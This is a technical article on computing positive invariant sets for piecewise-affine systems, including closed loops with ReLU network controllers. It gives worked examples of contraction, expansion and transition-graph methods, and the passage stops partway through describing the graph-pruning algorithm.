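# Computing Positive Invariant Sets for Piecewise-Affine Systems from Transitions Between Linear Regions

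## Piecewise-affine systems, ReLU networks and sets that trajectories cannot leave

A piecewise-affine (PWA) system is a dynamical system whose state space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own affine rule for the motion (multiply the state by a matrix and add a constant). Engineers use them to model machines that switch between modes and to approximate nonlinear processes. PWA systems also arise when a neural network built from rectified linear units (ReLU, the function max(0, x)) controls a system or models its dynamics, because every such network is a PWA function of its input.

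A positive invariant set is a set of states that trajectories starting inside it never leave. If the set contains no unsafe state, every trajectory that starts there is safe for all time. *Robust constraint satisfaction* (Kerrigan, 2000) states that a system can satisfy its constraints for all time if and only if its initial state lies in an invariant set. For a PWA system, finding such sets is largely a geometric problem of working out which states in one region move into which other region, and whether any of them end up outside the allowed states.

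### Regions, rules and time

A polyhedron is the intersection of finitely many closed half-spaces, so a matrix H and a vector K describe it completely, as the set of all x with Hx ≤ K. It may extend to infinity; a polytope is a polyhedron that does not. A partition cuts the state space into polyhedra R_1, …, R_N that together cover it and overlap at most along their boundaries. A PWA map f then attaches a matrix A_i and a vector c_i to each region:

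f(x) = A_i x + c_i whenever x lies in R_i.

Each region is convex, but a union of regions need not be. For this reason, Grieder, Raković and colleagues (2005) work with finite unions of polyhedra throughout *Invariant Sets for Switched Discrete Time Systems Subject to Bounded Disturbances*. The invariant sets of PWA systems are often such unions.

Points on a shared face belong to two closed polyhedra, so they need a convention. Biswas, Grieder and colleagues (2005), in *A Survey on Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, forbid overlaps so that every state has exactly one successor. They let neighbouring regions share a face when f is continuous, because both regions' rules then give the same successor there. If f is discontinuous, the modeller has to assign each face to one region, for instance by using half-open intervals.

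The word "linear" causes some confusion because machine-learning texts usually speak of continuous piecewise linear functions. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that these are actually piecewise affine. A linear region is therefore a polyhedron on which one affine rule holds, including its constant term.

In discrete time the map gives the next state, x(k+1) = f(x(k)). In continuous time it gives the velocity, so the trajectory solves dx/dt = f(x). *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (Samanipour and Poonawala, 2026) uses the continuous-time form, with bounded polytopes as regions. The choice affects what a proof has to check. A continuous-time trajectory is an unbroken curve, so it can leave a set only through the boundary. Nagumo showed in 1942 that, for closed sets and equations with unique solutions, a condition on the velocities at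 the boundary determines whether trajectories can leave. A discrete-time state can jump from deep inside a set to a point outside it, or between regions that do not touch, so checking the boundary alone does not prove that trajectories stay in the set.

### Why a ReLU network is a PWA map

Take a network with one hidden layer, y = W_2 max(0, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2, where the maximum acts on each entry separately. For a given input x, write down a 1 for every hidden neuron whose entry of W_1 x + b_1 is positive and a 0 for every other neuron. This list of bits is the activation pattern of x. As long as the pattern stays fixed, the ReLU operation does nothing more than multiply each entry by its bit. A diagonal matrix D carrying the bits can therefore replace it:

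y = W_2 D (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2 D W_1) x + (W_2 D b_1 + b_2).

The right-hand side is affine in x. This also holds for a deeper network, where the product has one such matrix per hidden layer.

The inputs that share a pattern form a polyhedron. Vincent and Schwager (2022) work this out in detail in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*. Each first-layer neuron's bit imposes one linear inequality on x. Once the earlier bits are fixed, the input to a neuron in a later layer is an affine function of x, so its bit also imposes one linear inequality. The region is the intersection of all these half-spaces. On a face between two regions, some neuron's input is zero, so the neuron outputs zero with either bit. The two affine rules therefore agree on that face, and the network is continuous.

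A network with N hidden neurons has 2^N conceivable activation patterns, but most of them do not occur for any input. Vincent and Schwager cite N^n, where n is the number of inputs, as a closer empirical estimate of the number that occur. One of their randomly initialised networks, with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons each, has 166 regions, compared with about a million conceivable patterns and an estimate of 400. Algorithms that list a network's regions are feasible for small networks because so few of the conceivable patterns occur.

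Conversely, Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* that a ReLU network with at most ⌈log2(n+1)⌉ hidden layers can exactly represent any continuous PWA function from n inputs to one output. Their proof writes the function as sums and differences of maxima, each over at most n+1 affine functions, and then computes each maximum pairwise using max(a, b) = (a+b)/2 + |a−b|/2. For several outputs, one can run such networks side by side. ReLU networks and continuous PWA maps are therefore the same class of functions. A PWA description lists every region and its rule, while a network's weights contain them only implicitly, and most of the computing effort goes into deriving the regions and rules from the weights.

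The equivalence depends on the activation function. Teichrib and Schulze Darup (2025), in *A mixed-integer framework for analyzing neural network-based controllers for piecewise affine systems*, treat maxout neurons, which output the largest of several affine functions. These neurons are also PWA and include ReLU and leaky ReLU as special cases. A network with a smooth activation such as tanh has no linear regions, so a PWA function can only approximate it.

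### A PWA plant with a ReLU controller

Suppose the plant (the thing under control) has a state x and an input u, and follows x(k+1) = A_i x + B_i u + p_i whenever the pair (x, u) lies in a polyhedron P_i. Teichrib and Schulze Darup use this form, in which the partition covers states and inputs jointly. Suppose further that a ReLU network chooses the input, so that u = K_j x + k_j on the network's region Q_j. Substituting gives

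x(k+1) = (A_i + B_i K_j) x + (B_i k_j + p_i).

This rule applies to the states x in Q_j for which the pair (x, K_j x + k_j) lies in P_i. Both conditions are linear inequalities in x, so together they define a polyhedron, and the closed loop is again a PWA system. If the plant has s regions and the controller has r, the closed loop has at most s·r regions, many of which may be empty.

The same argument applies to more than two components. Vincent and Schwager study an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. One network approximates the camera image in a given state, a second turns the image into a rudder angle, and a third models how the aircraft moves. Composing the three gives a single ReLU network that maps each state to the next, and is therefore a PWA system with no external input.

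### Where PWA models come from

Hybrid systems are the oldest source of PWA systems. They combine continuous quantities with discrete modes, such as the speed of a car with the gear it is in. Several communities devised their own formalisms for them. *On Hybrid Systems and Closed-Loop MPC Systems* (Bemporad, Heemels and De Schutter, 2002) lists five classes, including PWA systems, that researchers had recently proved equivalent. Some of the equivalences need extra assumptions, for instance that certain variables stay bounded. A hybrid system of this kind is already PWA, so modelling it as one introduces no approximation error.

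Model predictive control (MPC) is another source of PWA systems. At every time step, an MPC controller solves an optimisation problem over a finite horizon and applies only the first input. When the plant and constraints are linear and the cost is linear or quadratic, the optimal input is a PWA function of the state. Explicit MPC computes this function in advance and stores it as a table of regions and rules. Biswas and colleagues note that the plant in closed loop with this controller is an autonomous PWA system. With a long horizon or many regions, solving the optimisation within each sampling period can become intractable, and designers then train a neural network to imitate the controller. Teichrib and Schulze Darup point out that the original controller's guarantees of stability and constraint satisfaction typically do not carry over to the network, so they have to be established again.

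A third approach learns all or part of the model from data. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) uses a pre-trained ReLU network as the complete model of how state and input determine the next state. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, add a network to a conventional plant model to capture only that model's residual error. Their plant model can be smooth and nonlinear, and then the sum is not PWA.

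A guarantee for an approximate or learned model extends to the real plant only if someone bounds the difference between the model and the plant. Teichrib and Schulze Darup treat the approximation error as a disturbance with known bounds. Samanipour and Poonawala compute a certificate for a PWA surrogate and then check it against the original nonlinear equations.

### A map on the interval from 0 to 4

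A one-dimensional system is enough to show most of what can happen. Let

f(x) = 0.5 relu(x) + 1.5 relu(x−1) − 2.5 relu(x−2) + 3.5 relu(x−3),

in discrete time, with the interval [0, 4] as the allowed states. This is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of four neurons. Moving to the right, another neuron switches on at each of the points 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each new neuron changes the slope. On [1, 2), for example, the first two neurons are active and f(x) = 0.5x + 1.5(x−1) = 2x − 1.5. On the whole real line the map has five pieces, counting the flat one to the left of 0. Arora and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer needs at least p−1 neurons for p pieces, so four is the minimum here.

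| Region | Rule | Slope | Fixed point | Effect on nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 = [0, 1) | x/2 | 0.5 | 0 | attracts |
| R2 = [1, 2) | 2x − 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | repels |
| R3 = [2, 3) | 3.5 − x/2 | −0.5 | 7/3 | attracts |
| R4 = [3, 4] | 3x − 7 | 3 | 3.5 | repels |

A fixed point is a state with f(x) = x. To find the fixed points of a PWA map, one solves A_i x + c_i = x in every region and keeps a solution only if it lies in the region whose rule produced it. A fixed point inside R_i attracts nearby states when all eigenvalues of A_i have magnitude below one. In one dimension, the only eigenvalue is the slope. The fixed point 0 lies on the edge of R1, so this test does not cover it, but it still attracts nearby states in R1 because the map halves every state there.

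Two trajectories show the effect of the repelling point at 1.5. From 1.4 the state goes to 1.3, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.35, and then towards 0. From 1.6 it goes to 1.7, 1.9, 2.3, 2.35 and 2.325, approaching 7/3 from alternating sides. Both trajectories stay within the allowed states, but every state above 11/3 leaves the interval in one step. For example, f(4) = 5.

### Positive invariance and its variants

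A set S is positive invariant when f(S) ⊆ S, that is, when every state in S has its successor in S. Equivalently, S ⊆ Pre(S), where the predecessor set Pre(S) consists of the states whose next state lies in S. Checking one step is enough because, by induction, every trajectory that starts in S then stays in S. In continuous time, S is positive invariant when x(0) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for every t ≥ 0. Many authors write "forward invariant" instead.

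In the example, [0, 1] is positive invariant because f maps it onto [0, 0.5]. The interval [1, 2] is not, since its image is [0.5, 2.5]. States in [1, 2] may still be safe, but this interval does not prove it. Invariance also does not imply that nearby trajectories converge to the set. The single point 1.5 is a positive invariant set, although trajectories that start near it move away. The states whose trajectories converge to a given equilibrium form its region of attraction.

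Any union of positive invariant sets is positive invariant, because each state's successor stays in whichever member of the union the state came from. The union of all positive invariant sets inside the allowed states X is therefore the largest such set, called the maximal positive invariant (MPI) set. If a trajectory remains in X forever, the points it visits form a positive invariant set, so they all belong to the MPI set. The MPI set therefore consists of exactly those initial states from which the system never violates its constraints, which explains Kerrigan's "if and only if".

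Stability analysis often assumes that such a set is given. Biswas and colleagues assume that the union of all regions is invariant, arguing that stability has no practical relevance if the state leaves the domain of the model. The example map on [0, 4] does not satisfy this assumption, so one would have to shrink the domain before applying their methods.

A set needs a stronger property to contain trajectories under disturbances. Let x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + w(k), where w may take any value in a bounded set W. A set S is robust positive invariant when f(x) + w lies in S for every x in S and every w in W. Suppose w ranges over [−0.1, 0.1] in the example. The interval [2, 3] is positive invariant without disturbance, since its image is [2, 2.5], but f(3) = 2, so a disturbance of −0.1 takes the state from 3 to 1.9. The smaller interval [2.1, 2.6] is robust positive invariant, since its image is [2.2,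 2.45] and the disturbance widens that only to [2.1, 2.55].

The requirement is weaker when the system has an input that can be chosen. A set S is control invariant ("controlled invariant" in Ye and colleagues) if for every x in S some allowed input u puts the next state f(x, u) in S. Adding an input between −1 and 1 to the example map makes the whole interval [0, 4] control invariant, because the map's largest value there is 5 and an input of −1 lowers that to 4. If there are also disturbances, the input is chosen first, so a set is robust control invariant if each of its states has an allowed input that keeps the next state in the set for every allowed disturbance.

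Grieder and colleagues give an example in which the only input is a choice between two linear rules. The state has two components, a disturbance of up to 0.1 acts on each, and the target is the box where both components lie between −1 and 1. The box contains no robust invariant set under either rule alone, but it does contain one when the controller can switch between the rules.

A set is control invariant if some controller can keep the state inside it. Designers use such sets to build safety filters and to keep an MPC problem solvable from one step to the next. Certifying a trained network that is already in the loop requires a set that is positively invariant under the closed-loop map, or robustly so.

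### Guarantees for all time

Simulation covers finitely many starting states for finitely many steps. In the example, a trajectory that starts at 3.501 triples its distance from the fixed point 3.5 at each step. After five steps it has reached only 3.743, which is still allowed, but on the sixth step it reaches 4.229, outside the allowed states. Starting closer to 3.5 delays the exit further, so for any number of steps T, some trajectories stay within the allowed states for T steps and leave afterwards.

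A T-step reachable set improves on simulation because it contains every state that a whole set of starting points can reach, but it still covers only T steps. Computing five steps from the interval [3.5, 3.501] also reveals no violation. The inclusion f(S) ⊆ S does not depend on T. If it holds for a set S of allowed states, every trajectory that starts in S stays in S at every later step. Such a set is called invariant, and Vincent and Schwager describe computing invariant sets as generally much harder than computing finite-time reachable sets.

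## Computing invariant sets by repeated one-step images and predecessors

One step of a piecewise-affine system can be computed exactly, and repeating this computation can produce a set that states never leave. Contraction starts from all allowed states and repeatedly removes those that leave the set, while expansion starts from a small invariant set and repeatedly adds the states that enter it. In both methods, once a step leaves the set unchanged, all later steps will too.

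### The predecessor set of a PWA map

The one-step image of a set S under a PWA map is the union, over all regions, of the sets A_i(S ∩ R_i) + c_i. The predecessor set runs the same rules backwards:

Pre(S) = ⋃_i {x ∈ R_i : A_i x + c_i ∈ S}.

Suppose R_i is the set of x with H_i x ≤ K_i, and S is the set of x with Hx ≤ K. The i-th piece of Pre(S) is then the polyhedron given by

H_i x ≤ K_i and H A_i x ≤ K − H c_i.

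Computing the piece therefore only requires stacking two lists of inequalities, and a linear program can check whether it is empty. This works even when A_i is singular, as it often is in ReLU networks because of inactive neurons. Finding the inequalities for a forward image is harder in that case because it requires a projection.

For S = [2, 3] in the example map, R1 contributes nothing, because its rule maps only x between 4 and 6 into S, and those points lie outside R1. R2 contributes [1.75, 2), R3 contributes all of [2, 3), and R4 contributes [3, 10/3]. The union of these pieces is Pre([2, 3]) = [1.75, 10/3].

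Both schemes depend on Pre being monotone: if S ⊆ T, then Pre(S) ⊆ Pre(T).

### Contraction from the allowed states

Let X be the set of allowed states. The contractive scheme is

X_0 = X, X_{k+1} = X_k ∩ Pre(X_k).

By induction, X_k consists of the states whose trajectories stay in X for at least k steps.

Every positive invariant set S ⊆ X is contained in every iterate X_k, and therefore in their intersection X_∞. The proof is by induction on k. The base case S ⊆ X_0 holds because S ⊆ X. If S ⊆ X_k, then S ⊆ Pre(S) because S is invariant, and Pre(S) ⊆ Pre(X_k) because Pre is monotone, so S ⊆ X_{k+1}.

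For a PWA map without an input, X_∞ is also invariant, which makes it the MPI set. If x is in X_∞, then for every k, x lies in X_{k+1} and hence in Pre(X_k), so f(x) lies in X_k. Therefore f(x) lies in X_∞. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, prove the corresponding result for linear systems whose matrix and disturbance may both vary from step to step. Their proof relies on Pre being monotone and on the predecessor of an intersection being the intersection of the predecessors, both of which also hold for PWA maps.

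If a controller can choose the input, this argument needs further assumptions, because the input that moves x into X_k may differ for each k. It is enough that f is continuous and that both X and the set of allowed inputs are closed and bounded. The inputs that move x into X_k then form a closed, non-empty set for each k. These sets are nested, so by compactness at least one input belongs to all of them, and X_∞ is the largest control invariant set.

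If X_{k+1} = X_k for some k, the computation can stop, and X_k is the MPI set, which is then finitely determined. Raković and Villanueva (2017) point out in *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* that X_k is invariant if and only if X_k ⊆ X_{k+1}, so no earlier iterate is invariant. A contraction that stops early, at X_k, therefore gives an outer bound on the safe states and proves safety for only k steps.

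The example shows this happening. With X = [0, 4], only R4 contains states that leave. If the upper end of X_k is b, the next upper end solves 3x − 7 = b, so its distance from 3.5 shrinks by a factor of three at every step:

X_k = [0, 3.5 + 0.5·3^(−k)].

The MPI set is [0, 3.5], and the iteration never reaches it. X_5 still contains the state 3.501, which leaves the allowed states on the sixth step.

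### Expansion from an invariant seed

The expansive scheme starts from a positive invariant set S_0 ⊆ X, the seed, and repeats

S_{k+1} = Pre(S_k),

counting only predecessors in X. Because S_0 is invariant, S_0 ⊆ Pre(S_0) = S_1, and by monotonicity the sets keep growing. Every iterate is invariant, since a state in S_{k+1} moves into S_k, which is part of S_{k+1}. One can therefore stop after any number of steps and still have a valid certificate for all time.

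Grieder and colleagues use the same algorithm for both schemes. The computed set shrinks when the algorithm starts from X and grows when it starts from an invariant target.

A seed can be built around a stable fixed point in the interior of a region R_i. Vincent and Schwager look for such a point by solving for the fixed point of each region's rule. In coordinates centered at the fixed point, the local rule is linear, z(k+1) = A_i z(k), and standard methods find an invariant polytope for it. Scaling this polytope by any positive factor keeps it invariant under the linear rule, so one can shrink it until it fits inside R_i, where the system follows that rule.

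In the example, 7/3 is a stable fixed point inside R3. There the rule is z(k+1) = −z(k)/2, so every interval centred on 7/3 is invariant under it. The largest that fits in R3 is [2, 8/3]. Benlaoukli, Olaru and Boucher, in *Computation and bounding of robust invariant sets for uncertain systems*, suggest a different seed: run the contraction on the region that contains the equilibrium. Applied to the closed interval [2, 3], this stops immediately, because that interval is already invariant. The whole of [2, 3] is therefore a seed, and expanding it gives

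S_k = [1.5 + 0.5·2^(−k), 3.5 − 0.5·3^(−k)].

At each step, the distance from the lower end to the repelling point 1.5 halves, and the distance from the upper end to 3.5 shrinks to a third. The interval [0, 1] is a seed for the other attracting point, 0.

| k | Contraction from [0, 4] | Expansion from [2, 3] | Expansion from [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 4] | [2, 3] | [0, 1] |
| 1 | [0, 3.667] | [1.75, 3.333] | [0, 1.25] |
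| 2 | [0, 3.556] | [1.625, 3.444] | [0, 1.375] |
| 5 | [0, 3.502] | [1.516, 3.498] | [0, 1.484] |
| Limit | [0, 3.5] | (1.5, 3.5) | [0, 1.5) |

Expansion finds only the states that reach the seed in finitely many steps. The states below 1.5 are all safe, but expansion from [2, 3] never adds them because their trajectories go to 0.

This limits the benefit of running both schemes together. Benlaoukli and colleagues do so to bracket the MPI set, and stop when the difference between the outer and inner sets, for instance in volume, is small enough. They describe both sequences as converging to the MPI set, but they prove only that the inner sets grow, the outer sets shrink and the MPI set lies between them. This does not imply that the difference tends to zero. With the single seed [2, 3], it tends to 1.5, the length of the missing interval. With both seeds, it is 2^(−k) + 3^(−k) after k steps,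 which is below 0.001 after ten. The only safe states never added are then the two repelling fixed points. A PWA system with several attractors therefore needs a seed for each, including attracting cycles.

Raković and Fiacchini's *Invariant Approximations of the Maximal Invariant Set or "Encircling the Square"* gives an iteration for linear systems with disturbances. Every set in the iteration is invariant, and the paper gives conditions under which the sets grow to the maximal invariant set.

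### When contraction stops

In 1991, Gilbert and Tan gave the classical condition under which contraction reaches the MPI set after finitely many steps. The condition is that the system is linear, x(k+1) = Ax(k), with all eigenvalues of A below one in magnitude, and that X is bounded with the origin in its interior. Because the powers of A shrink to zero, A^(k+1) maps all of X into X for some k. Every state in X then satisfies the constraint at step k+1 automatically, so X_{k+1} = X_k. Their theorem also covers constraints on an output Cx, provided the outputs over time determine the state.

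To illustrate the theorem, let A have rows (0.8, 1) and (0, 0.8), and let both components of the state lie between −1 and 1. Both eigenvalues are 0.8, but the corner (1, 1) moves to (1.8, 0.8), so the box is not invariant. The thirteenth power of A is the first that maps the box into itself, so the contraction must stop by step 12. It stops at step 6, and the resulting polygon can serve as a seed in a larger PWA system.

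Raković and Villanueva extend finite termination to polynomial maps. They require X to be closed and bounded, and every trajectory that starts in X to converge to a stable fixed point in the interior of X. The conclusion also holds for continuous PWA maps. The fixed point has a neighbourhood from which trajectories never leave X. Because X is closed and bounded and f is continuous, there is a single K such that every trajectory from X enters this neighbourhood within K steps. A trajectory that stays in X for K steps therefore stays in X forever, and the contraction stops by step K.

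The example on [0, 4] does not satisfy this condition, because it has two attractors and some of its trajectories escape. Restricting the allowed states to [2.2, 3.4] satisfies it, as every trajectory from there converges to 7/3. The first step removes the states between 2.6 and 3.067, which the map sends below 2.2. The second removes those between 3.2 and 3.356, which it sends into the first gap. The third step removes nothing, so the MPI set is

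[2.2, 2.6] ∪ [3.067, 3.2] ∪ [3.356, 3.4], rounded to three decimals.

The allowed set is a single interval and the map is continuous, but the invariant set has three separate pieces, so a method that searches only for convex invariant sets cannot find it.

### Disturbances

With an additive disturbance w from a set W, a state x belongs to Pre(S) only if A_i x + c_i + w lies in S for every w in W. Equivalently, A_i x + c_i must lie in the Pontryagin difference S ⊖ W, the set of points that stay in S after any w in W is added. The containment proof and the argument for the limit apply unchanged.

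On the example with disturbances of up to 0.1 in either direction, the lower end of the contracted interval moves from 0 to 0.2, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.35, and then towards 1.6. The upper end falls from 4 towards 3.45, so the largest robust positive invariant set is [1.6, 3.45]. The disturbance removes all of [0, 1.5] because the attractor at 0 lies on the edge of the allowed states, and a disturbance of −0.1 pushes the state out. Wang and Axehill prove a general criterion for exponentially stable linear systems with bounded disturbances and closed constraints. Such a system has a smallest non-empty closed robust invariant set, and the maximal robust invariant set inside the constraint set X is non-empty if and only if X contains this smallest set.

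Rakovic, Grieder and colleagues (2004), in *Computation of invariant sets for piecewise affine discrete time systems*, extend the computation to constrained PWA systems with bounded additive disturbances. They show how to compute the maximal robust invariant set and derive conditions under which finitely many steps are enough to compute it. They then use the set as the target of a controller that drives the state into it in minimum time.

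Even for linear systems, the iteration may not terminate when there are disturbances. Ossareh and Kolmanovsky note in *Complexity bounds for the maximal admissible set of LTI systems with disturbances* that describing the maximal set may require infinitely many inequalities. The usual remedy is to tighten the steady-state constraint slightly, which gives a somewhat smaller set that finitely many inequalities can describe.

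### What each step costs

If S is a union of M polyhedra and the map has N regions, computing Pre(S) means checking N·M combinations, each of which may yield a polyhedron, so the number of polyhedra can grow by a factor of N at every step. In *Non-Smooth Model Predictive Control*, Lazar, Heemels and colleagues give the corresponding worst case for the PWA version of the standard algorithm as s^i one-step sets at iteration i, where s is the number of regions. With four regions, that is about a million sets at the tenth iteration.

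Actual counts are often far lower, because most combinations are empty and many pieces are redundant. Grieder and colleagues obtained 346 sets in 23 iterations for their example of switching between two linear rules, this time without disturbances. The computation took 34 seconds on a 2.4 GHz Pentium IV. If the number of sets had doubled at every iteration, it would have exceeded eight million. To limit growth, they recommend discarding any polytope that the others cover, but they warn that the number may still rise quickly.

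Several of the operations are expensive in themselves:

- Testing whether X_k = X_{k+1} means comparing two unions of polyhedra, which requires set differences. Subtracting one polyhedron from another can leave several pieces.
- The Pontryagin difference of a union is not the union of the differences. For W = [−0.1, 0.1], treating [0, 1] and [1, 2] separately gives [0.1, 0.9] and [1.1, 1.9], while the correct result for the joined interval is [0.1, 1.9]. Working piece by piece is safe but loses states.
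- An input adds projections. Vincent and Schwager describe a general procedure that first collects the combinations of state, input and disturbance whose successor misses S. Projecting out the disturbance gives the pairs of state and input that can fail. The procedure removes these pairs and projects the remainder onto the state space, so each step takes two set differences and two projections.

Benlaoukli and colleagues try to reduce the number of combinations by enclosing each polytope in a box and using a search tree to find the boxes that overlap. Their formula selects polytopes whose boxes overlap the box of R_i, but a discrete-time state can jump from R_i to a distant region. Missing such a jump only slows the growth of an expansion, whereas it can make a contraction discard safe states and stop being an outer bound. Using the box around the image of R_i avoids the problem.

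Computing a smaller invariant set can also save work. Lazar and colleagues consider a PWA system that is linear in each region around the origin. They ignore which rule applies where and keep a state only if every rule sends it into the current set. If the starting set is convex, each iterate is a single convex polyhedron, and an iteration needs only one predecessor set per region. The resulting set is invariant for the original system but generally not maximal, and the method fails if switching freely between the rules would be unstable. Analysing the regions separately and joining the results also reduces the work.

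How the iteration is written also affects the running time. Wang and Axehill compare three versions: intersecting Pre(X_k) with X, intersecting it with X_k, and adding only the constraint that the state at step k+1 be allowed. All three produce the same sets, but in experiments with linear systems their speeds differed substantially, depending on the number of matrices, the number of steps and how the program removes redundant inequalities.

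### A robot monitor from 2026

Both schemes remain in use. For example, Vincent and Schwager apply contraction to a learned pendulum model and expansion to a learned van der Pol oscillator. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (Nenchev and Sotiriadis, 2026) uses contraction to monitor a robot that must keep revisiting several areas. Each area has an uncertainty value that falls while the robot observes the area and rises otherwise. The monitor raises an alert when the combined state leaves a precomputed invariant set, ideally before any uncertainty value crosses its limit.

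For a simple case with two areas, Nenchev and Sotiriadis computed both a separate set for each area and a single set for the whole system. The separate sets consist of 12 and 18 polytopes and took 2.4 and 3.4 seconds to compute. The set for the whole system, which has one more state variable and one more mode, consists of 610 polytopes and took 3,319 seconds. For a real robot in a labyrinth with ten areas, they considered the full set intractable and computed ten separate ones, which took between 111 and 154 seconds each.

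They also state that the separate sets together are equivalent to the full one, but this is doubtful. Their definition, taken literally, requires the state to remain in the set for every allowed velocity. No non-empty set can satisfy this, because a robot that keeps driving in one direction leaves the bounded workspace from any starting point. The non-empty sets they report would make sense as control invariant sets, for which one suitable velocity is enough. The equivalence can then fail, because a robot may be able to keep either area's uncertainty below its limit, but not both at once. The combined monitor could therefore miss some failures that the full set would detect.

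## Building the transition graph and reading invariant sets from it

Each step of a set iteration can multiply the number of polyhedra, so Grieder (2004), in *Efficient Computation of Feedback Controllers for Constrained Systems*, warns against overrating proofs that the iteration terminates. Even fifty steps may be too many for current hardware.

Another approach needs less computation because it keeps the regions whole and records only which region can follow which. It uses a transition graph, a directed graph with one node per region and an edge from i to j when some state in R_i moves to R_j in one step. *On the construction of invariant sets for piecewise affine systems* (Benlaoukli, Hovd and colleagues, 2009) combines this graph with a separate analysis of each region to construct the MPI set. The graph alone also yields invariant sets, but they are often smaller.

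### One linear program per pair of regions

Let R_i be the set of x with H_i x ≤ K_i, as before. The graph has an edge from i to j if some x satisfies

H_i x ≤ K_i and H_j (A_i x + c_i) ≤ K_j.

The first condition places x in R_i, and the second places its successor in R_j. Both are linear in x, so a linear program can check whether any x satisfies both. The solutions form the part of Pre(R_j) that lies in R_i, but building the graph only requires checking whether this set is empty. Biswas and colleagues therefore first fill in a table of possible transitions, then compute the sets of states that make them.

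In the example map, R2 has the rule 2x − 1.5. A transition from R2 to R3 requires 2 ≤ 2x − 1.5 ≤ 3, so x must lie between 1.75 and 2.25. Some of these states are in R2, so the graph has an edge from R2 to R3. A transition from R2 to R4 requires x ≥ 2.25, and R2 contains no such state.

When the inequalities have no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that we can prove this by multiplying them by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them to get a contradiction. For R2 and R4, the inequalities include x ≤ 2 and −2x ≤ −4.5. Twice the first plus the second gives 0 ≤ −0.5. Any proof of invariance relies on the absence of certain edges from the graph, and a separate program can use the multipliers to check each absence without solving the linear program again.

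A disturbance w in W adds variables to the test, and the second condition becomes H_j (A_i x + c_i + w) ≤ K_j. An edge then means that some state and some allowed disturbance produce the transition. Yordanov and Belta (2010), in *Formal Analysis of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, also allow the entries of A_i to vary within a polytope. The image of a region under all these matrices need not be convex, so they use its convex hull, which they compute from the extreme matrices and the vertices of the region. The resulting graph includes every possible transition but may also have edges that no trajectory uses.

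### Discarding pairs with bounding boxes

A partition with N regions has N² ordered pairs, counting each region paired with itself, and most pairs have no edge. Biswas and colleagues tested stability methods on controlled PWA systems with two state variables, whose partitions had between 29 and 201 regions and at most 515 transitions. The largest partition has 40,401 pairs, so at least 98.7% of its linear programs would be infeasible.

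To avoid solving a linear program for every pair of regions, Biswas and colleagues enclose each region, and the image of each region, in a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the box around the image of R_i does not meet the box around R_j, there is no edge from i to j. Finding a box means minimising and maximising each of the n coordinates, so the two boxes for a region take 4n linear programs. In two dimensions, that is 1,608 programs for 201 regions and 80,000 for 10,000 regions, which form 100 million pairs. Checking whether two boxes meet takes only a few numerical comparisons. Biswas and colleagues found this the most effective method for complex partitions. In their study, preparing to search for piecewise quadratic stability functions, including building the graph, took about ten seconds per system.

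Overlapping boxes do not prove that an edge exists. For example, if the image of R_i is a thin strip along the diagonal of a square, its box is the whole square, which also meets a small region in a corner far from the strip. Pairs whose boxes overlap therefore still need the linear program. One can also skip the linear programs and keep an edge for every such pair. The graph then has some unnecessary edges, but the sets it certifies are still invariant.

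### States on shared faces

Treating all regions as closed in the test can add edges that exist only because two regions share a face. In the example, the closed region R3 = [2, 3] maps onto [2, 2.5], which touches the closed region R2 = [1, 2] at the point 2. The test then gives an edge from R3 to R2, although the point 2 belongs only to R3.

One remedy is to make the regions disjoint, as *Overapproximating the Reachable Values Set of Piecewise Affine Systems* (2015) does by describing them with both strict and weak inequalities. Linear programming solvers do not accept strict inequalities directly, so one can require each strict inequality to hold with a margin t and maximise t. An edge exists if the maximum is positive.

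Grieder and Biswas et al. instead check whether any state in the interior of R_i moves to R_j. Grieder does this to keep the set of states that make the transition full-dimensional, which works if A_i is invertible. Leaving out the boundary of R_i is safe for a continuous map, because if the interior of a region moves into a closed set, the boundary does too.

For a discontinuous map, the interior test can give a wrong answer. Let the allowed states be [0, 2], with f(x) = 1 − x on [0, 1) and f(x) = x + 5 on [1, 2]. The interior of the first region maps onto itself, so the test finds no edge to the second region and would certify [0, 1) as invariant. But the state 0 moves to 1 and then to 6, which is outside the allowed set. Testing closed regions finds the missing edge.

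Yordanov and Belta use open regions and disregard the faces, arguing that faces have measure zero and that no real application can detect an exact equality. They note that faces do matter when a trajectory starts in the faces and remains there, or starts inside a region and lands on a face. The second case can happen in ReLU networks, because a singular A_i can map a whole region into a face. Closed regions are safer if the faces might matter, but they add a few edges to the graph.

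### A node for leaving the allowed states

One extra node represents all states outside the allowed set X. Suppose X = {x : Gx ≤ g}. For each row of G, a linear program maximises the corresponding entry of G(A_i x + c_i) over R_i. If any maximum exceeds the matching entry of g, region i has an edge to the outside node. In the example, successors from R1, R2 and R3 are at most 2.5, while R4 contains the state 4, which moves to 5.

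Yordanov and Belta give the outside node one outgoing edge, a self-loop, so a trajectory that leaves X counts as outside forever, even if the original map would bring it back. This is appropriate for safety because the trajectory has already violated the constraints.

Some states in X may be unsafe, such as positions occupied by an obstacle. Regions that are entirely unsafe can be merged with the outside node. If only part of a region is unsafe, one first cuts the region along the faces of the unsafe set. The pieces keep the same affine rule, so the cut changes the partition but not the system.

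### Deleting every region that may lead outside

The algorithm for finding an invariant set works backwards from the outside node:

1. Mark the outside node.
2. Mark every region that has an edge to a marked node.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no new region, then delete all marked nodes.

There are N regions, so at most N rounds mark anything new. If the program stores each node's incoming edges, it needs to check each edge only once. The marked regions are exactly those with a path to the outside node.

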